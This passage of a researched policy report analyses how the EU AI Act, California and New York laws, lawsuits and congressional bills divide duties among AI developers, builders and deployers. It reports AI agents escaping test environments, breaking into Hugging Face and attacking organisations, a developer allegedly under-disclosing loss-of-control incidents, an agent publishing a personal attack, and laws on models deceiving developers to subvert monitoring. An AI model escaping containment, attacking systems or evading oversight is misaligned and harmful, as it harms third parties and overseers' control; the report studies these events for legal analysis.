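A firm can take on a provider's duties without meaning to. Under Article 25 of the Act, quoted in activeMind.legal's *Article 25*, a distributor, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it. It also becomes the provider if it changes the purpose of an ordinary system in a way that makes the system high-risk.

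If the furniture shop starts pasting job applications into its customer-service assistant and asking it to rank them, the shop becomes the provider of a high-risk system, because recruitment is a high-risk use. The shop must then meet requirements written for software companies, and the builder is no longer the provider of that system.

The shop cannot do this alone, because it has never seen the builder's prompt or tested the model. The builder must therefore cooperate. In July 2026 the European Union specified that this includes giving the shop enough technical documentation to assess compliance, telling it about known limitations and failure modes, and allowing it targeted access for testing. A firm that breaks this duty now risks a fine. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* puts the maximum for most such breaches at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide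 turnover.

The builder owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. This exception is fair to a builder that never wanted its assistant used on job applications, but it leaves the shop, which knows least about the system, with all the provider's duties and no right to the information it needs to fulfil them.

Firms that supply parts for a high-risk system must also agree in writing with the system's provider on what information, access and help they will give. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but developers of general-purpose models are not, even if they publish the weights. A vendor of hiring software could use this rule to ask a model developer for its bias test results. But the two firms still have to negotiate the details, and Cobbe and colleagues found that AI suppliers often offer take-it-or-leave-it terms.

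The same amendments make it easier for each firm to look for bias itself. Testing whether a tool disadvantages disabled applicants may require data about their health, which EU law normally restricts. Providers of high-risk systems could already use such data in exceptional cases, and the amendments extended this permission to deployers and to providers of other systems and models. But a firm that relies on it may not pass the data to anyone else. An employer could test its own applicants' results but not use this permission to send their health records to the vendor, so nobody could combine the data from several employers.

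### Disclaimers and general-purpose systems

A general-purpose chatbot or agent can rank job applicants. Its provider might hope to avoid the Act's duties for high-risk systems by forbidding such uses in its terms of service.

Gardhouse and colleagues explain that, under draft guidelines the Commission published on May 19, 2026, a general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless its provider explicitly limited its purpose and excluded high-risk uses in all the relevant materials, including instructions and contracts. A disclaimer would not change the classification if those materials suggested that a high-risk use was feasible and reasonably foreseeable. For example, a company that advertised an agent as a recruiter could not avoid the classification by forbidding recruitment in its terms of use.

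The guidelines were still a draft in late July 2026, when the law firm Paul, Weiss described them in *Next stop on the digital omnibus*. Even a final version would only give the Commission's interpretation, which the EU's Court of Justice could reject.

The draft would stop companies from promoting a use while disclaiming it. It would do less about a company that excludes recruitment in all its documents but sells a system that readily ranks CVs. An employer that used the system to rank CVs anyway could become its provider under Article 25, and because the exclusion was clear, the seller would not have to help. A written exclusion may achieve little by itself, as with the toys advertised as running on Gemini despite Google's ban on products for minors.

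### Retraining and the one-third test

Article 25 covers changes to systems. For changes to a model, the Commission uses a test based on computing power. A firm that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a general-purpose model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*:

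C(modification) > ⅓ × C(original)

If the firm neither knows nor can estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models (Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*). Even if the firm exceeds the threshold, its duties cover only the modification. The test does not apply to the original developer, whose later training counts as work on the same model (law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models*, 2025).

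Few firms will ever reach this threshold. A common approximation for the computing power used in training is

C ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where the parameters are the weights that each token passes through. If a firm retrains all of these, their number is the same on both sides of the test, so only the amount of text matters. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the firm would need more than 5 trillion. Even at 10,000 tokens each, the 40,000 prompts that Perplexity used to retrain R1 would come to only 0.4 billion tokens, or less than a ten-thousandth of the threshold.

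The Commission set a high threshold to support innovation, and a small firm that teaches a model legal vocabulary should not have to document it like a frontier developer. But computing power is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. Perplexity's small modification transformed R1's answers on Chinese politics, and a similarly small one could remove a model's safety training. Scaffolds and system prompts involve no training, so a firm can use either to change a model's behaviour a great deal without becoming a model provider.

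The one-third threshold may not be rigid. According to Freshfields, what matters is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the Commission assumes such a change above one-third. The Commission may therefore be able to argue that a smaller but dangerous modification also counts. For most modified models, however, only the rules on systems will apply to the firm that made the change.

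### Agents and the information gap

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents make this division of duties harder to apply. The Act rests on the assumptions that firms can define a system's limits when they release it, that its risks will stay fairly stable and that each firm's role will be clear. An agent can take on new tasks and tools after release, and its risks change with them.

Agents also widen the information gap between the firms that know a model and those that know how people will use it. An agent's builder depends on the model developer's assurances about how the model behaves, but the developer cannot foresee every risk that a particular scaffold, set of tools and workplace will create. The builder therefore has to keep reassessing risks after release and may need new information from the developer each time.

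The scaffold experiments support this argument, since the same model gave different results depending on how the surrounding program divided its work. The help that the EU specified in 2026 closes only part of the gap, because a first provider owes it to a firm that turns its system into a high-risk one, but not to the many builders whose agents do ordinary office work.

The Act's requirements for high-risk systems are also difficult to apply to agents. Providers must state how accurate their systems are and which measure they used. The provider of a tool that reads handwritten postcodes can count the correct answers. But there is no agreed right answer when an agent negotiates a refund, and the agent may get the money back by means its user would never have approved.

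The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models partly addresses the criticism. Under its safety and security chapter, developers of models with systemic risk test them with tools and scaffolds, including on multi-step tasks. They must examine at least four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also bring in outside evaluators, collect incident reports and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is not, they must restrict the model or hold it back.

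The code also requires developers to assign responsibility internally. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the eighth commitment requires a company to decide who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who checks that the process works. The company must also give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

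These tests could reveal that a model in a scaffold can break into computer networks, but they are much less likely to reveal that a hiring agent prefers some names to others, because ordinary discrimination is not among the four required risks. The developer also tests with its own scaffold, which may differ from the builder's. The code therefore narrows the information gap for the gravest risks but does little to narrow it for the everyday faults that most builders and their customers will meet.

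A company that follows the code has good evidence that it complied with the Act, but the AI Office can still find that it broke the law. Gardhouse and colleagues write that following the code creates a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators would have to assume that the company complied, but the 2026 amendments contradict this. In the preamble to the amendments, the European Union states that such codes grant no presumption, although providers may rely on codes that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

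### The ban on "nudification" apps

The Act's ninth ban, which took effect on December 2, 2026, covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse.

A provider breaks the ban if producing such images is the system's purpose. It also breaks the ban if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them without significant technical changes and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to make the images, so an advertising agency that uses a poorly protected image tool for lawful work does not break it.

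The European Union does not forbid developers from building a model that can make such images. They can add safeguards at any layer, for example by cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse or filtering its output. But because the ban applies to systems, a company has to protect each system it offers. If Grok's own website could still undress people in photographs, as reporters found in January 2026, the limits on X would not be an adequate defence for the website.

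The ban would cover only some of what people asked Grok to do. It is limited to intimate body parts and sexually explicit activity, and excludes realistic images of partly naked people that show neither. An edit that puts a woman in a bikini without her consent would therefore usually fall outside it. Most of the successful requests that Fontana and colleagues studied were for more revealing clothes, and many of the resulting images may still be legal under the Act, though other laws may protect the people shown.

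A company that runs a website can watch for misuse and block it, but it cannot change a file that someone has already downloaded. The European Union accepts this limit and asks providers only for corrections that are reasonable given how they distributed the system, including through open-source release. A developer that publishes an image system therefore has a strong reason to build in safeguards before release.

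### Enforcement since August 2026

Duties for new general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their extra duties. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, found the office much more cooperative before August and thinks it now expects providers to have their documents ready.

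The AI Office has also opened a reporting channel for firms that build on general-purpose models. A firm that finds a fault in a closed model can now report it to the AI Office, which has power over the developer, as well as to the developer.

In July 2026, the European Union postponed the rules for high-risk systems, saying that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules moved from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment, education and credit, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 25* shows that Article 25 belongs to the same chapter as these rules, so the first provider's duty to help is also postponed.

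Even after those dates, a high-risk system that was already on the market by then will come under the rules only if its design changes significantly, although systems used by public authorities must comply by August 2030. A vendor could therefore release a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling it without meeting the new requirements. If the vendor later replaced the language model inside the tool, it would have to decide whether that was a significant change in design. The experiments on hiring bias suggest that the swap often should count as one, because models given the same CVs and instructions can differ in how they treat applicants.

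For now, the EU can enforce the duties of model developers but not most duties of those who build or deploy high-risk systems. The main exceptions are bans and transparency duties. Until the end of 2027, an applicant in the EU who suspects that software rejected her unfairly will have to rely mainly on older anti-discrimination and data protection laws.

### Models used only inside a company

The AI Office's first major dispute concerns models that were not in any customer's product. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic said Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

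The AI Office asked both companies for more information because it considered their published documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic Over Agents* (2026), which cites Euronews. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies (The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026)).

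It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Both incidents happened during tests, so legal experts doubted in October that the AI Office could act. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The escaped agents acted in the real world, but neither company has suggested that it meant to test them there.

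Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies cannot assume the Act exempts models they use only internally. OpenAI reported that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in. The Act's preamble offers some support for Andrš's view, since it exempts a company's internal use of its own model only if that use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A model that writes much of the code for a company's products might fail the first condition.

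If a company later sold the model that had escaped, the Commission could also treat the escape as a failure to assess risk during that model's development. Its guidelines, as Orrick summarises them, count a developer's work on a model after the main training run as development of the same model, whether before or after release. According to The Next Web, people familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during development. The argument would be weaker for a research model that the company never released.

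The dispute shows a limit of assigning duties by role. An internal model has no outside builder or deployer, so if the Act does not apply to the developer at that stage, it does not apply to anyone. Only the developer could have prevented these break-ins, and the victims of an internal model may have no relationship with the company.

### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

The AI Act is mostly about preventing harm, and its fines go to public budgets. An injured person seeking compensation can instead use the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024. Member states must write it into national law by December 9, 2026, and it covers products placed on the market after that date.

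The directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, and it also covers makers of components. A component can be a digital service that the product needs in order to work, which seems to include a model that a toy reaches through an API.

Suppose a talking toy bear tells a child in France where to find matches and how to light one, and she burns her hand. Her parents could claim against the toymaker. They could also claim against the model's developer if the toymaker chose to include the model as a component and a defect in the model made the bear defective. If both companies are liable, the parents can recover the full amount from either one, and the companies must then divide the cost between themselves. Contract terms like OpenAI's, which make toymakers responsible for children's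 safety, could affect that division but not the parents' claim.

The developer would have a defence if the defect came from the bear's design or from the toymaker's instructions. It might argue that a clear answer about matches is harmless from a general-purpose model and dangerous only in a toy for small children. The parents would reply that the developer knew its safeguards weakened in long conversations. A court would have to decide which layer was at fault, which PIRG's tests of Kumma did not settle.

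The directive gives claimants some help with this. If they show that their claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence and presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect if the product broke a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. Breaches of the AI Act may therefore make it easier to win compensation, but claimants will have fewer breaches to cite before 2028 because the high-risk rules have been delayed.

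Many of the harms in the earlier cases fall outside the directive. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, but not discrimination or purely financial losses, so neither a rejected job applicant nor the customer with the cracked sofa could claim under it. It also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If the toymaker had built its bear on such a model, the parents could hold the toymaker liable for the model's defects, but not the model's publishers.

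## How American statutes and courts divide duties

The United States has no federal law like the EU's, which gives each role in the supply chain its own duties. California and New York have passed laws covering the few companies that train the largest models, and courts settle most other disputes under older rules on defective products, negligence and deceptive business practices.

### California's SB 53

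California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 1, 2026. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), binds anyone who trains a "frontier model", a general-purpose model that takes more than 10²⁶ operations to train. That is ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The operations counted include later fine-tuning by the same developer. If the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has additional duties.

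| Duty | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report when deploying a new or substantially modified model | Yes, covering intended uses and restrictions | Yes, adding summaries of its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Within 15 days | Within 15 days |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | No | Yes, with a review every year |
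| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | No | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Civil penalty for a violation | None | Up to $1 million |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, either kind of developer must tell the authorities within 24 hours. Because the penalties apply only to large developers, the state could not impose them on a start-up that had raised billions from investors but had few sales.

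The compute threshold leaves out many widely used models. By DeepSeek's published figures, the base model for R1 used 37 billion parameters for each token and 14.8 trillion tokens of text. The approximation used for the EU's one-third test gives

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

operations, about a thirtieth of California's threshold. SB 53 would not have required a transparency report for R1, however much political censorship its weights contained.

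The law also concerns only catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Biased hiring software and a toy bear that tells a child where to find knives both fall outside this definition.

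Within those limits, the access mode makes almost no difference under SB 53. A developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which covers chatbots, APIs and downloadable files. Hosts, builders and deployers have no duties under the law unless they also train frontier models. Builders do get some information, because the transparency report must list a model's intended uses and general restrictions. But a new system prompt probably does not make a model "substantially modified", so a change like the one behind Grok's antisemitic posts would not require a new report.

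SB 53 covers use inside the company separately from deployment. A large developer's framework must address the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. By contrast, it is uncertain whether Europe's AI Act applies to models used internally at all.

The duty to report incidents is narrower. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and no one was reported hurt in the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Another category, which requires no injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The deception must also occur outside a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI's models escaped during cybersecurity tests, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether their behaviour met this definition.

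### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 but wrote that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had agreed on changes with the legislature, which she signed in March 2026.

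The changes brought the law close to SB 53. The original bill covered models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final version adopts California's definition. It also requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California and defines catastrophic risk the same way, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. A developer's duties in New York therefore depend as little as they do in California on whether it sells a chatbot or an API.

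The biggest practical difference is how quickly developers must report incidents. The deadline is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York also creates an office in its Department of Financial Services that runs the law and can write further rules. Davis Polk says both this office and the state's attorney general can enforce duties against large developers. California's emergency office receives reports, but only the attorney general can sue for penalties.

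### California's AB 316

AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, has no size threshold. Since January 1, 2026, anyone in California who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed someone may not argue in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

Those three verbs cover most of the supply chain. The developer trained the model, a firm that fine-tuned it has modified it, and a builder, a business such as the furniture shop, or a private person running an agent uses it. If Scott Shambaugh could sue MJ Rathbun's operator in California, the operator could not argue in defense that the agent had decided by itself to attack him. A store that only stocks a talking toy may have done none of the three.

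AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously, but it creates no new liability. Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The injured person must still prove her case, and a defendant may still dispute causation or foreseeability, or blame another firm, as a toymaker might blame OpenAI for the model in its talking bear.

How a court divides the blame can decide how much the injured person receives. Suppose a child in California burns her hand after following a toy's advice, and a jury finds the toymaker 60 per cent at fault and the model developer 40 per cent, and awards $50,000 for medical bills and $100,000 for pain. In a negligence case, California's Proposition 51 lets the family collect all the medical costs from either company, but each company owes only its share of the damages for pain. If the toymaker is bankrupt, the family gets $90,000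 from the developer instead of the full $150,000. Under the EU's product liability rules, two liable companies would each owe the whole amount.

The operator of an agent might instead argue that nobody could have foreseen what it did. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that this defence should often fail, because a harm is foreseeable if harm of that general kind was foreseeable, even if nobody could have predicted exactly how it would happen. After several published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions, anyone who deploys an agent should expect that kind of harm. Many of the rulings they cite are Australian or English, so a Californian court need not follow them. But the argument weakens a defence based only on an agent's unpredictability. Rathbun's operator would have a stronger defence if no earlier agent had published a personal attack.

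### Suits over ChatGPT

When a company runs its own chatbot on its own model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, no other supplier shares the blame.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. They allege that the product was defective and that OpenAI was negligent and failed to warn of its dangers. According to their complaint, OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, yet the conversations continued. Proving this would count heavily against OpenAI on both control and foreseeability, because the company could have intervened and had information suggesting that it should.

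In its response, OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. With no other firm in the supply chain, the company's defence focused on causation and the user's own conduct.

State attorneys general have relied more on what OpenAI told the public. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14, alleging that OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, especially for children. Tech Policy Press, reporting on these suits in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, also counted more than a dozen private suits against the company. The claims in all of these suits remain unproven allegations.

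### Google's role in Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide at 14 after months of talking to characters on the chatbot app Character.AI. She sued its maker, Character Technologies, in a federal court in Florida in October 2024. She also sued Google, where the company's founders had worked on earlier chatbots.

Her claim against Google relied on a rule written for physical parts such as brakes and valves. Under that rule, a component's supplier can be liable if the component itself was defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in integrating it into the finished product and the integration made the product defective.

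In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let the component claim proceed. Garcia had alleged that Google contributed technology to the app, supplied cloud computing for it and took a substantial part in integrating its models. The judge also allowed a claim that Google aided the wrongdoing, because Garcia alleged that Google knew of the dangers. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it.

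As in *Mobley v. Workday*, the judge had to assume the allegations were true. Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial. Neither the ruling nor the settlement establishes that Google was liable or that its technology was defective.

The ruling may also have little bearing on an ordinary API. Google allegedly had much closer ties to Character Technologies than a model developer has to one of its thousands of API customers. A parent suing OpenAI over Kumma would probably find it hard to show that OpenAI took a substantial part in designing the bear. She would have a better chance of arguing that GPT-4o was itself a defective component, because its safeguards weakened in long conversations.

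This test gives suppliers an incentive to stay out of their customers' safety work. A developer that sends engineers to help a toymaker write safe instructions becomes more involved in the product, and so easier to sue. A developer that sells access by credit card without asking questions is less likely to meet the "substantial part" test, although its customers probably need more help. A court could reduce this incentive by also considering what a careful supplier would have found out about its customers.

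### California's suit over OpenAI's internal tests

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. No customer had been using the agents that carried it out. The complaint alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

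SB 53 covers internal use, but the claims Xinhua describes rest on older laws. One is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta also calls the company a "public nuisance", a claim that usually concerns interference with rights shared by a community. Since the agents broke into one company's systems, the state will have to show that OpenAI's testing endangers a much wider group.

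In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. OpenAI also said it had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The fact that a risk is common in the industry does not excuse a company from guarding against it, and may even make the risk easier to foresee.

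The penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be only $400,000, though it could count violations in other ways. Bonta has also asked the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, which may matter more. The case has just begun, and no court has ruled on whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate.

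### Three proposals in Congress

A federal law could change this division of duties, but as of early December 2026 Congress has not passed one. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the government could limit how fast their capabilities grow. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The bill's sponsors, two Democrats and one Republican, have released only a discussion draft. Most of its measures would not begin for 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could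 begin issuing emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the testing. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would also rely on independent organisations but would set no binding federal safety standards.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act sorted developers into three tiers. Anyone who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have had to provide transparency and incident reports, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have needed a safety framework and an annual audit. The top tier, which raised those thresholds to $5 billion and $10 billion, included about five companies. The middle tier would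 have covered well-funded laboratories that sell relatively little, because it counted spending as well as revenue and set a much lower revenue threshold than California's.

The proposals have changed most on preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. In June, a draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Their July bill would have stopped states from passing new laws on developers' transparency, audits and incident reports (*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*). A Senate draft would have given AI firms a duty of care but overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

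None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws. Rep. Sara Jacobs's office (2026), in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling". SB 53, the RAISE Act and California's ban on chatbot toys could therefore remain in force wherever they are stricter. A later compromise could bring preemption back, particularly if its sponsors need votes from members who want a single national rule.

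### Choosing by size and choosing by control

When a legislature sets thresholds, a company can know its duties before it trains a model. It can count its training operations and revenue without waiting for a judge to decide how much influence it had over a product. Thresholds also spare small firms the cost of preparing for catastrophes that their models are unlikely to cause.

But a company's size is only loosely related to whether it can prevent a particular harm. FoloToy, which fixed Kumma without retraining the model, is far too small for SB 53 to cover. OpenAI is large enough, but the law's duties concern catastrophic risks, and none of the bear's answers in PIRG's tests involved one. A law that covers only the firms that train the largest models will miss faults that builders introduce.

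Courts can hold a firm of any size liable based on what it controlled and what it should have foreseen. That let Garcia bring claims against Google and Mobley bring claims against a software vendor. But someone usually has to be hurt first and then have the money and evidence to sue. When the companies settle, as they did in Garcia's case, other suppliers still do not know how involved they can be in a customer's product without becoming liable.

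Statutory duties can make court cases easier to prove. Under SB 53, the law's duties add to those under other laws and do not limit existing remedies. If a large developer's published framework identifies a danger, the company will struggle to argue later that nobody could have foreseen it. Incident reports and summaries of internal risk will help less, because the law exempts them from public records requests. An injured person may need a court order to see them.

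The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act would combine the two methods. Congress would name the developer as the responsible party in advance, but the developer would pay only after its model had harmed someone. As Hashim and colleagues describe the rule, Hugging Face could bring a claim against OpenAI without having bought anything from the company. Shambaugh might also have a claim, but he would first have to learn which company's model wrote the attack.

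## Proposals for where the duties should lie

American statutes assign responsibility by a firm's size, and once someone has been hurt, courts look at what the firm controlled. Economists who study accidents look instead at the cost of reducing harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which draws on the legal economist Steven Shavell, would place liability on the party that can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost. If several firms could each reduce it, any firm that escapes liability will spend too little on prevention.

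This rule doesn't specify which firm should bear the duties, so people who accept it can still favour placing them on the developer, on builders and deployers, on both, or on whoever has control in the particular case.

### Duties on the model developer

The case for binding the developer is that many products can depend on one model. Suppose a thousand firms build on a model whose safeguards weaken in long conversations. If the developer retrains it, the repair reaches every product that takes the new version. Otherwise each firm must discover the fault itself, and most can only work around it with prompts and filters.

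If a developer gives a skewed guideline to the people who rate its model's answers, the result can reach every product at once unless something downstream catches it. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) compares this kind of fault to what reliability engineers call a common-mode failure, in which all the backup copies share one defect. In most institutions, by contrast, several people consider an important decision and can catch one another's mistakes. Developers are also easier to supervise than builders because there are far fewer of them.

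Singhal nevertheless opposes making the model the centre of regulation. Under laws such as California's SB 53, large developers write safety frameworks for their own models and must follow them. Singhal argues that this provides security, meaning that the model stays within limits its developer set. The international standard that Singhal cites defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable by society's values, including risk from reasonably foreseeable misuse. A developer could fully comply with its framework while products built on its model hurt people.

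A legislature could answer part of this objection by setting the standard itself instead of leaving it to the developer. It would still have to deal with the fact that the developer does not know what each product is for.

### Duties on builders and deployers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known argument for looking beyond the model in their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal's email tricks the reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may say only that a project is due and that the details are attached. The model that wrote the email had no access to the harmful attachment, so a developer could stop its model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all.

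Narayanan and Kapoor find the same difficulty in other kinds of misuse. Most questions that a bioterrorist would ask concern ordinary biology. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context later. They therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, for example, work whether a person or a machine wrote the message.

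The argument that a model lacks context is weaker for agents. When an agent writes the email, builds the fake login page and collects the passwords, its model handles the whole fraud and could refuse. But a criminal could switch between several companies' models, as MJ Rathbun's operator did, so that no model received all the steps.

The essay's argument mainly concerns misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor say it applies less strongly to bias and accidents. They also make an exception for sexual images of children, which a model should refuse to produce because they are harmful however they are used. In a reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor do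 not call model training useless.

They would require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse, so the duties would not all fall on builders. They also think developers have a moral duty to cover some of the costs of harmful uses, because developers profit from the beneficial ones, but they see no legal tool for making developers pay.

Supporters of duties for builders can find better evidence in the toy bear's instructions about matches and in the hiring bias that appeared when Karvonen and Marks added details about the employer. In both cases, the firm that knows where the model will be used has to do the testing.

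But a builder cannot retrain a closed model, and a law that binds only builders may give the developer a reason to do less.

### How a weak rule on builders can lower safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, examine this danger with a game in which two firms move in turn. A developer brings the technology to safety level β₀. A specialist, which corresponds to the system builder, then brings it to a final level β₁. The product earns r for each unit of final safety, and the developer gets a share δ of that revenue. Each firm's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds, so each further unit costs more than the last. The payoffs are

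developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

specialist: (1−δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁−β₀)²

where c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety work is for each firm. Either firm can also walk away, which leaves both with nothing.

The specialist moves last, so it takes β₀ as given. Another unit of safety earns it (1−δ)r and costs 2c₁(β₁−β₀), and it stops when the two are equal:

β₁ = β₀ + (1−δ)r/2c₁

It therefore adds the same amount whatever the developer has done. The developer can predict this, so it knows that each unit it adds will raise final safety by one unit. It gains δr per unit at a cost of 2c₀β₀, and stops at

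β₀ = δr/2c₀

When r = 4, revenue is split equally (δ = 0.5) and c₀ = c₁ = 1, the developer brings safety to 1 and the specialist adds 1 more, so final safety is 2. Each firm earns 2 × 2 − 1 = 3.

Now suppose a law requires a final safety level of at least θ and binds only the specialist. The developer can carry on as before, or it can do nothing and let the specialist reach θ alone. Doing nothing earns it δrθ at no cost. Writing β₀* and β₁* for the levels without regulation, the developer prefers to do nothing if

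δrθ > δrβ₁* − c₀(β₀*)²

Since β₀* = δr/2c₀, the last term equals δrβ₀*/2. Dividing by δr gives the range of floors that lower safety:

β₁* − β₀*/2 < θ < β₁*

The upper limit exists because a floor above the unregulated level cannot reduce safety as long as the specialist complies. This simple formula applies when the specialist can do all the work alone without making a loss, which requires θ ≤ (1−δ)r/c₁. In the example that limit is 2, so every floor between 1.5 and 2 backfires. With a floor below 1.5, the developer keeps working and the floor changes nothing.

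The table shows the results of several rules.

| Rule | Developer's level β₀ | Final safety β₁ | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Floor of 1.8 on the specialist | 0 | 1.8 | 3.60 | 0.36 |
| Floor of 2.2 on the specialist | 0.10 | 2.2 | 4.39 | 0 |
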